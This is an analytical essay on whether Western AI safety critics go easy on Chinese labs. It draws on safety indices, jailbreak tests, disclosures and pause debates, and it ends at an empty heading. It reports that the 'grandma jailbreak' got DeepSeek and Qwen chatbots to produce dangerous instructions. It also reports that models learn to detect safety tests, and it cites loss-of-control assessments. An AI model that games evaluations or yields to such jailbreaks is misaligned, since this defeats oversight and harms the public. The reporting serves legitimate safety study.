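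The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, grades companies from both countries. In its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the highest grades, in the C range. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, and so did two American companies, xAI and Meta. The index therefore supports the claim that the best American labs do better than the Chinese ones, but not that American labs in general do.

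The reviewers also found that Chinese firms have a stronger baseline of accountability than Western ones on some indicators. They attributed this to Chinese law, which requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and to voluntary national standards that describe how to manage risks.

By July 2026 the American companies had moved further ahead in disclosure, though a company can disclose much more without becoming much safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. All five are American or American-owned, and they include Meta and xAI, which were in the lower group the previous year. The institute complained that these frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

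### Measuring promises against conduct

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, has made one of the most direct cases for scrutinizing Chinese developers. He was responding to an opinion article in *Nature* which said that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should engage with it. Colville agreed that international cooperation was necessary, but wanted people to judge Chinese promises by how Chinese models behave.

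The China Media Project tried simple jailbreaks on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, including the "grandma jailbreak", which puts a dangerous request inside a sentimental story about a grandmother. Both chatbots produced instructions for making drugs, poisons, explosives and a biological weapon. Colville says the grandma jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but that OpenAI had long since blocked it. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of the prompts.

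This was a demonstration by a small team, not a systematic test. Colville also unfairly compares the five minutes it took to jailbreak the Chinese models with the seven hours Britain's AI Security Institute needed at the upper end for a set of anonymous models. But better evidence also suggests that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak. In its own technical papers, DeepSeek reports a jailbreaking rate up to three times those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI found an even larger gap in its September 2025 tests.

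Colville's other evidence is about what "safety" means. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge to test their models. Some Western researchers took this as a sign that Chinese and American developers were coming to agree on catastrophic risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us."

The China Media Project compared the pledge with standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. Ten of the 17 companies had helped write them. The standards require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values," such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. In the sample questions, some support for human rights and for Uyghur culture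 counts as dangerous. When Colville's team asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programs, the DeepSeek and Zhipu models recommended none and produced stock statements about the government's work for ethnic groups.

Chinese companies do a lot of testing before release, but much of it is for political content. This testing weakens the excuse that they lack the staff or experience to test models. Critics also have a reason to name the danger they mean, since a Chinese lab can truthfully say that its model passed a safety review.

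Colville goes beyond the two companies and concludes that people should expect "China first, not safety first" whenever those priorities conflict. The jailbreaks cannot support that claim about the government, for which Colville relies on policy documents that treat AI as a source of national power and on cases in which local officials ignored safety rules to promote growth. Readers could accept the test results and still think Beijing would keep an agreement that served its interests.

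Researchers can apply the same method to American companies. Colville opens by noting that many leading developers have abandoned safety commitments they made at international summits. A researcher who checks only Chinese promises would also be applying a double standard.

### What changed in late 2026

Several Chinese companies became more careful soon after the period that SemiAnalysis studied. When Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model on November 4, it said it would publish the weights and system cards within days. Thorbecke reports that the card was 81 pages long and included independent evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. The card may still have been late by SemiAnalysis's stricter count, which requires results by launch. But for an open-weight model, publishing the weights is the irreversible step, and Tencent planned to release the card at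 about the same time.

Thorbecke describes four other changes. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu did security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship model and did not publish the weights of the more powerful version.

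These steps offer different amounts of protection. An outside assessment makes a danger known but does not reduce it. DeepSeek's also seems to have come late, since CAISI could already test V4 Pro by May. A staged release gives a company a chance to find problems before everything is public, though the company cannot recall what it has already released. Keeping a model closed preserves the most control but gives up the openness that made Chinese models popular.

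Limiting a model's abilities still helps after someone has removed the safeguards from its open weights. A model that never learned much about breaking into computers is harder to misuse, because someone has to teach it the skill, not just remove a refusal. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse, according to Chang (2026), *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. Such limits are better evidence that a company takes a risk seriously than a long document would be, because they make the model less useful to customers who need these skills to find and fix flaws in their own software.

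Anyone who quotes the 3.6% figure should also mention these changes, because an equal standard requires critics to report improvement as readily as failure. However, steps taken by five companies over a few weeks do not show that the industry has changed, and those companies might not repeat them for their next models.

### Did outside criticism cause the changes?

Nobody has shown that it did. Thorbecke sees pressure from debates abroad about AI's dangers and, increasingly, from within China, but quotes no company on its reasons.

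Moonshot provides the best evidence that foreign criticism influences Chinese developers. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3 could carry out much of a simulated cyberattack and did not prevent attempts to use it for one. Within months, Moonshot's next version had weaker cyber abilities, a change that closely matches the complaint. The evidence from Zhipu is weaker. CAISI noted in July that the company had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and Zhipu reviewed the security of its next model before releasing the weights.

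DeepSeek's assessment looks more like a response to Chinese policy than to CAISI's criticism. In September, Beijing released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI. DeepSeek then commissioned a study of that risk, whereas CAISI had complained about jailbreaking and hijacked agents.

Chinese companies had other reasons to expect stricter rules. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. The same month, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought new rules might be imminent as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the world's best. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering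 the whole life cycle of AI. A company that expects such a law may prefer to adopt its own safeguards first.

Chinese institutions had also been testing these companies' models for some time. In July 2025 the government-affiliated research institute CAICT evaluated two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and three as low risk. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so they put less public pressure on any one company than a report naming it would. Still, complete silence from Western safety researchers would look odd, because they would be saying less about Chinese models than an institute close to the Chinese government does.

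The SemiAnalysis study probably had little influence on Tencent's card. Reuters covered the study on October 9, less than four weeks before Tencent launched Hy4, and Tencent must have chosen Hy4's training data well before that. Earlier criticism may still have influenced the card.

Outside criticism and Chinese regulation could also work together. A Chinese official who reads that a British and an American institute found a dangerous ability in Kimi K3 may ask Moonshot about it. Outsiders could not then tell which of the two had led the company to change. For the double-standard argument, it may be enough that the criticism did not visibly prevent the changes. Several of these companies became more open about risk in the same autumn that Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive of Cold War thinking.

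### Equal standards and equal attention

A common reply to the charge of a double standard is that critics should focus on the labs they can influence. American safety researchers know people at American labs, share a language with them, and can take complaints to legislators, courts and journalists with power over those labs. They have few of these advantages with a company in Beijing or Hangzhou. A researcher could therefore apply the same standard to every lab and still spend most of their time on American ones.

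This is a good reason to give Chinese labs less attention, but not to ignore them, because a complaint that nobody has made yet is often more useful than one the company has heard many times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first report on an American lab has a 10% chance of getting it to fix a fault, each further report on that lab has half the chance of the one before, and a first report on a Chinese lab has a 4% chance. If the faults are equally serious, the researcher should write about the American lab twice. A third report would have only a 2.5% chance, so the researcher should write about the Chinese lab next.

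American critics also have some influence over Chinese labs. Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models, and they can ask for a safety report before adopting the next one. Moonshot may care more about these customers than about an American nonprofit's opinion.

The reply also works better for some kinds of silence than for others. A researcher who writes only about OpenAI, and says so, misleads nobody. But a ranking of the world's most careless labs gives readers a false picture if it leaves out the Chinese ones, and so does telling a journalist that an American lab has the worst safety record while knowing of a Chinese lab with a worse one.

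Opponents of criticism can also say that they are trying to prevent harm, not favoring Chinese labs. If publishing a true complaint about a Chinese lab would make a dangerous race more likely, they can privately hold the lab to the same standard and still decide not to publish. This position can be consistent, and it makes the dispute depend on how large the harm is. But they should then also weigh the side effects of criticizing American labs. The Global Times used American accusations of regulatory capture in its case against Anthropic, so nationalists in China also benefit from what Americans write about American companies, yet few safety researchers think this is a reason to stop writing it.

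Some people excuse the Chinese labs because US export controls have left them short of chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the annual AI conference in Shanghai, lists safety evaluation among the work that the shortage restricts. The shortage may explain why a small company runs fewer tests, but not why a company publishes nothing about the tests it did run, since writing them up takes no extra chips. The excuse is also weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, which are among the richest technology companies in the world.

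### American labs that do badly

The third step of the argument was that Chinese labs mostly have worse practices. If some American labs are as bad, nationality is a poor guide to which labs deserve criticism.

In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute put xAI and Meta in the same lower group as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. "American labs" is therefore too broad a category for a fair comparison, because a contrast between careful American developers and careless Chinese ones doesn't account for xAI and Meta.

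The lab Neo Research also tested models from both countries. It measured evaluation awareness, meaning how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In its reasoning on one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

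The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, nearly 80%. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, added that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this kind of problem, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability. Neo thus criticized the Chinese labs while reporting that an American model had the worst result on the same test, and readers could see both. The finding also makes an 81-page system card less reassuring, because good test results mean less if a model can tell that it is being tested.

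Safety researchers sometimes criticize labs that do not have the worst records. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its signatories said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

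Anthropic had been in the top group of the 2025 AI Safety Index, and xAI in the lower one. If people criticized labs in proportion to their bad practices, they would have targeted xAI and several Chinese companies before Anthropic. The signers had other reasons to choose Anthropic. It presents itself as the responsible lab, so the charge that it breaks its promises hurts it more than it would a company that promised little. Its employees are also more likely to care what safety researchers think.

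Capability is another reason to focus on American labs, and the double-standard argument doesn't account for it. The danger of a model depends on what it can do as well as on how carefully its maker tests it. A lab with excellent reports and the most powerful model may create more risk than one with no reports and a model several months behind. People who fear self-improving AI above all can therefore focus mostly on the American labs closest to it without applying a double standard. There is less reason for that focus among people who mainly fear cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a weaker open-weight model may be enough for an attacker, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

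The statement is therefore not proof of a double standard. One of its signers was Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which grades Chinese and American companies on the same index and gives Chinese labs poor grades. Tegmark also lends his name to a campaign against one American company. It seems defensible to give one company more attention while judging all of them by the same standard.

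### The cost of seeming soft

The last step of the argument is that silence makes the critics less credible. Politicians certainly draw criticism for appearing friendly to China. Opponents attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for taking part in a panel with Chinese scientists. Safety researchers who favor cooperation with China face the same suspicion, and Bill Drexel observed that their praise for Chinese AI rules was poorly received in Washington.

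People in this position would be harder to dismiss as naive about China if they had publicly criticized Chinese labs, for example by faulting DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without documented tests. But this might not have helped Sanders much. Many of those who object to sharing a platform with Chinese scientists object to the contact itself, and a complaint about system cards probably wouldn't change their minds. Nobody appears to have measured whether even-handed critics get a better hearing in Congress.

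Wanting to avoid looking soft can also distort criticism. Someone who criticizes Moonshot mainly to look tough may choose an easy target, exaggerate a test result, or leave out an American model with the same fault. That would give hawks a stronger quotation and Chinese readers good reason to call the critic biased.

Even-handed criticism also helps people who want the two countries to trust each other, because it makes favorable findings about Chinese labs believable. Readers learn little from a commentator who would praise almost any Chinese lab or a hawk who would call almost any Chinese model unsafe. If a researcher who had never criticized a Chinese lab read all 81 pages of Tencent's card and reported that the work was sound, skeptics in Washington would have little reason to listen.

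## If safety researchers stay silent, who speaks about Chinese labs?

When a Chinese lab releases a powerful model, reporters and congressional staff want to know how dangerous it is. If safety researchers won't answer, they will ask the people who are most ready to, who work at security think tanks, American AI companies and organizations set up to help the United States compete with China. Those people's account of the danger then becomes familiar, and their remedies seem obvious. Someone who argues against silence for this reason can accept that criticism does some harm, as long as they believe that others will criticize Chinese labs anyway and that safety researchers would do it better.

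### What the other critics want

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* is a good example from a security think tank. Three analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote it in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Much of it is about safety. They warned that DeepSeek's weak safeguards let people with no technical skill produce working malware, and that criminals were already using DeepSeek to make software that steals passwords. They also objected that DeepSeek keeps users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

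The analysts blamed the weak safeguards on the Communist Party's "desire for speed and influence." They gave no evidence that officials had told DeepSeek to skip safety work, and a startup has its own commercial reasons to release a model quickly.

They wanted the government to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok. They also wanted a federal agency to keep testing AI models for cybersecurity risks, and suggested that other governments prohibit any model whose developers neglected safety. Many safety researchers would support the testing. The ban would address the complaint about data better than the one about malware, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights doesn't need DeepSeek's app.

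Other security writers favor different mixes of safety work and containment. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* recommends stronger export controls, limits on Chinese open models in critical American systems, and research on detecting backdoors (hidden behaviors that a developer could plant in a model). In the Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire supports a narrow dialogue on AI safety but wants it combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls.

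Among American competitors, Anthropic has made the fullest case. Its *2028* (2026), the policy paper that angered Chinese state media in May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese labs catch up. As part of its argument, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety results as of 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

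Anthropic argues that close competition makes companies and governments less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, since the leading team in its model takes more precautions when it is further ahead. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The policies in Anthropic's paper are tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI. None of them commits American labs to slow down or calls for Chinese labs to test anything, although four months later Amodei proposed that democracies use their lead to slow down.

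Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It also objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, but then calls the competition "in large part a race for compute."

The paper appeared on May 14, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. In an account of the summit, Fudan University mentions the paper right after a congressional bill to restrict China's access to chip-making equipment. Chinese readers who see the two together may well conclude that American concern about safety is part of the effort to restrict China. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

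Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to carry on the work of the national commission he had led. Its stated mission is to help America win a technological and economic contest by 2030, and it mostly recommends ways to strengthen American technology, such as more investment and closer work with allies. For an organization with that mission, a dangerous Chinese model is a reason for America to move faster, while a safety researcher might see it as a reason for both countries to slow down.

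### What a safety researcher could add

These critics tend to group together several complaints about DeepSeek that call for different responses. A safety researcher could separate them by asking which would still apply if the company were American.

| Complaint | Would it apply to an American lab? | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Yes | Mandatory tests for every developer |
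| Anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights | Yes | Limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models |
| User data stored in China | No | Keeping the app off sensitive devices |
| Censorship of political topics | Rarely in the same form | Disclosure, and a choice of other models |

The first two complaints concern severe risks and have little to do with nationality. The other two matter to users and governments but are not reasons to expect a catastrophe.

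Safety researchers can also check comparisons with American models. The CSIS article misreports one, from a Cisco test in which DeepSeek's model failed to block a single harmful prompt. It says OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 64%, but those figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. GPT-4o blocked only 14% and Gemini 36%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked 4%. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 74%. DeepSeek still came last, but some leading American models were nearly as easy to jailbreak. Anyone who works with such tests would probably have found the article's figures surprising and checked them against Cisco's.

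A well-designed comparison can also show whether nationality explains a difference between models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes tests of 13 models for early signs that a system might escape human control. They include models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, as well as GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also include Qwen models of several sizes, three of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. If the larger Qwen models behave worse than the smaller ones, or reasoning changes the result, readers can see that size or design affects behavior among one Chinese company's models.

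Safety researchers are also more likely to propose alternatives to containment, but they are not the only ones who do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported official talks between the US and Chinese governments because it expected Chinese models to match the cyber abilities of the best American ones soon, and because a model from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Mark MacCarthy has argued for regulating Chinese models instead of banning them. Hawks would therefore not be the only ones discussing Chinese labs if safety researchers stayed silent. The larger loss would be in technical work, because fewer policy analysts can run the tests or notice when someone has taken the results to mean the opposite of what they show.

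### Joining the chorus

The argument that silence cedes the subject to hawks depends on safety researchers drawing attention away from hawks when they speak. But a striking test result can also increase the total attention paid to Chinese labs, and hawks may get most of the increase.

Suppose newspapers publish ten comments on a new Chinese model, all from hawks. If a safety researcher supplied two of the ten, readers would see eight hawkish comments. But if the researcher's finding made the model a bigger story, newspapers might publish 15 comments, three from safety researchers and 12 from hawks who cite the finding. Hawks supply 80% of the comments in both cases, but in the second, readers see two more hawkish comments than if the researcher had said nothing. Both cases would look like successes in a study that measured only the hawks' share.

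To find out which of these happens, someone could follow individual findings through news reports, hearings and bills, and count how often hawks spoke about the model before and after each finding. Comparing models that safety researchers criticized with models they ignored would help if the models had similar abilities. Otherwise the comparison would mislead, because researchers tend to criticize the most powerful models, which draw hawks' attention anyway.

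It also matters how much of a finding others repeat when they cite it. A researcher might report that a Chinese and an American model share a flaw, and recommend testing both. A senator who repeats all of this has adopted the researcher's view, but one who mentions only the Chinese model and asks for fewer rules on American labs is using the researcher's credibility without adopting that view.

Some members of Congress have cited safety findings as part of a US–China race narrative, while others have cited them in letters about government testing. CSIS used the same safety complaints to support both a ban and continued testing.

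Better information does not always change how people describe Chinese AI development. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, briefed more than a dozen institutions, including CSIS, on its 2023 report about safety work in China. A later CSIS article still contrasted careful Western companies with a Chinese approach driven by the Party. Its three writers may never have attended the briefing, which is a common problem when trying to inform a large institution.

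### Critics inside China

If Western criticism is too easy to use in a race narrative, Chinese researchers might criticize Chinese labs instead. They test Chinese models and sometimes name them. According to ChinAI, a group at Peking University found that a short question about paths in a tree, a structure used in computer science, could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) singles out DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the model that DeepSeek released without documenting any safety tests. Without jailbreaks, Speciale failed 11.67% of the safety tests, compared with 0.33% for the standard V3.2. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 45.33% for Speciale and 9.60% for V3.2. The paper suggests that Speciale's safety mechanisms may have structural defects, which is as blunt as most Western criticism.

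*DeepSight* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranks 14 models on severe risks. Models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu make up the lowest tier. A low rank here is not as bad as it sounds, since only about 13 percentage points separate the top model from the bottom one, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but first on one of the nine measures.

Chinese researchers can evidently publish bad results about famous companies, at least in technical papers. Asking the government to stop a release would probably be harder. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national goals. Shanghai AI Laboratory is also close to the state. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an AI safety standards group whose vice-chairs, according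 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, include an official from a Ministry of Public Security research institute.

The government-affiliated institute CAICT has more influence over the industry but reveals less. It rated two of the 15 models it tested in 2025 as high risk. It also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack, without naming the model. For its 2026 tests, CAICT invited companies to register and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Companies that expect to do badly may not register.

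State-affiliated testers may also have different priorities from Western safety researchers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one think tank found most coding models poorly protected against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

Concordia itself comes closest to what a Western safety researcher would do. Its monitoring platform tracks 15 developers from both countries for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of its first report in 2025, risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low. The biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply, and so did the loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok. Misuse risks from DeepSeek,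 Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then fell. A hawk could quote the Tencent result, but the Grok result makes it hard to use the report to argue that only Chinese developers are careless.

Concordia AI has kept publishing uncomfortable findings. Its *AI Safety in China* posts include a May 2026 report that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and a September article on whether it is safe for China to publish the weights of its best models. Concordia presumably needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies to do this work, which gives it a reason to choose its words carefully. This caution need not affect its test results, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests on open-weight models.

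China's official counterpart to the British and American safety institutes is much less useful as a critic. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions that includes CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. When Singer and colleagues studied it that June, it represented China abroad and advised the government but did not test models itself. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its founders said they had government support, but their exact relationship with the state was unclear.

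People connected with the network can speak frankly about AI in general. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Criticizing Chinese labs seems harder. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the network's most prominent champion, announced the network in an article that also defended open-source models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US Should Jointly Advance AI Safety," 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua presents recent statements by the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu as evidence that the two countries increasingly agree about safety. That may help the talks, but it doesn't show whether either company tests its models well.

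Chinese criticism also has trouble reaching Washington. Concordia's database shows Chinese safety research growing from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Yet The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at the country's leading university. Meanwhile, a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American discussions of AI safety and report on them every day. Western researchers could correct some of this imbalance by citing Chinese tests. When a complaint about DeepSeek comes from Peking University, it is harder for the Global Times to call it a Cold War script or for a hawk to use it as proof that nobody in China cares about safety.

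### Critics in other countries

International bodies are harder to accuse of serving one side, but they usually avoid judging companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had writers from several countries, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, aims to establish what experts agree on about AI's abilities and risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics such as how to evaluate systems and assess the risk of losing control. A document that needs the agreement of experts from rival countries is unlikely to include a claim that DeepSeek skipped its tests. But it can establish what a proper test looks like, which gives critics a standard that isn't purely American.

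Government institutes outside the US and China can assess models by name, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3. But it published that assessment jointly with the US government, so Chinese readers had little reason to see it as neutral. Singapore may be better placed, since it has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese network, on tests that try to provoke unsafe behavior. The academy is on a US trade blacklist, which makes similar work harder for Americans.

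Independent groups outside the US and China have the most freedom to criticize. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that its safety lagged far behind its capability. The Next Web covered the result in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article identifies the model as Chinese, but its headline attributes the gap to open-weight release, which American labs could also choose, rather than to the model's country of origin.

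## Does faulting Chinese labs weaken the case for a pause?

The most common objection to pausing AI development is that China would continue. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people who defend American strategy on these grounds begin by saying they are not China experts.

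Criticism of Chinese labs bears on the claim that China won't slow down. Suppose a safety researcher shows that a Chinese lab released a powerful model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. One reader may conclude that a lab this careless would ignore a pause, so America has to stay ahead, while another decides that the lab shouldn't be building stronger models and the two countries need an agreement with inspections. Both accept the finding but disagree about whether the Chinese government can restrain its companies, whether outsiders could verify compliance, and whether a lab's conduct today predicts what the state would do under a treaty.

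### Three proposals that people call a pause

The objection works best against a unilateral pause, in which American developers stop regardless of what China does. The main campaigners mostly ask for an international pause instead. PauseAI, an activist group that Scott Alexander calls the most extreme organization in this debate, says on its website, "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty." It says China would have to sign too, and expects China to want a treaty that guarantees other countries will stop and includes enough enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, also wants an international halt. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, called in September 2026 for the United States and China to slow down together.

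These are conditional pauses, in which each country stops only if the other does. Domestic safety rules, by contrast, require American companies to test their models and disclose the results, but let them keep building.

| Proposal | What it needs from China | Effect of a report that a Chinese lab is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Nothing | Weakens the case, because a careless lab could take the lead |
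| Conditional pause | A promise that others can check | Lowers trust in the promise, but makes an agreement more valuable |
| Domestic safety rules | Nothing | Small, unless the rules slow American labs a lot |

The first row needs a qualification, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American ones by studying their releases and, according to Anthropic, by training on answers from American models. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too. But they would still have their own researchers and chips, and a long enough pause would let them catch up, which anyone who thinks Chinese labs are careless has good reason to fear.

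### Trump and the "gift to China"

President Trump raised the objection several times in the days after Amodei's essay. On September 13 he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would help address the risks. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China," according to Chitwood (2026) in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) summarizes Trump's argument as a claim that any slowdown would squander the American lead.

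Trump also claimed that Xi Jinping had "just announced" a hands-off policy towards AI in China. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Two months later, however, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) portrays Trump as the more reluctant of the two, although he said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails."

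Trump does not mention how Chinese labs test their models in these reported remarks. His argument depends on the American lead, and he could have made it even if every Chinese lab had published excellent safety reports. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and the same is true of his argument. If safety researchers stopped criticizing Chinese labs, the main reason these politicians give for opposing a pause would therefore remain.

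Leavy (2026) develops the argument further in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy reads the plan as requiring that a model's owner be able to withdraw it if it is faulty, which rules out open-weight models. China already leads in these models, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and Leavy worries that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese technology.

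Safety criticism of Chinese labs counts against part of this argument. A very powerful open-weight model is dangerous whichever country it comes from, so a country gains little by winning that contest. Leavy could reply that depending on Chinese technology is bad even if the models are safe. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns political influence, so a missing safety report is not evidence for or against it.

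### Can Beijing restrain its companies?

The Chinese government has plenty of experience controlling AI companies. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world. In four years, officials have built a system that requires companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks it did not dramatically slow innovation. They started with rules on what AI may say online and have since added labeling requirements for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and the first safeguards for AI agents.

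So when a Chinese lab skips tests for biological risks, a likely explanation is that the government didn't require them. That suggests something about the government's priorities, but it doesn't show that the government can't control the lab. Still, a pause would need more than the government's current powers. Most of the rules govern services that companies offer to the public, while a pause would require officials to stop training inside a company, possibly for years.

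Whether Beijing would want to do this is harder to judge. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders view the country's technology and economy. If those leaders tighten control when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind, an American campaign to widen the lead would make Chinese restraint less likely.

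The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea." Officials who believed the warning would have to restrain this kind of work, and so far there is no public sign that they have tried.

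The evidence on what people around the government think is better. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that much of China's technology and policy community was skeptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced AI and interested in slowing down as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang don't name these people, and stress that the wider community is in no way embracing the idea.

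They also describe something close to a natural experiment. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said publicly that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government made no official statement. The official condemnation came only after Amodei's September essay, which combined a similar proposal with hostile passages about China. That essay also attracted more attention everywhere, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who cites the September condemnation as proof that China won't slow down should explain why the earlier calls drew none.

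### Could anyone check?

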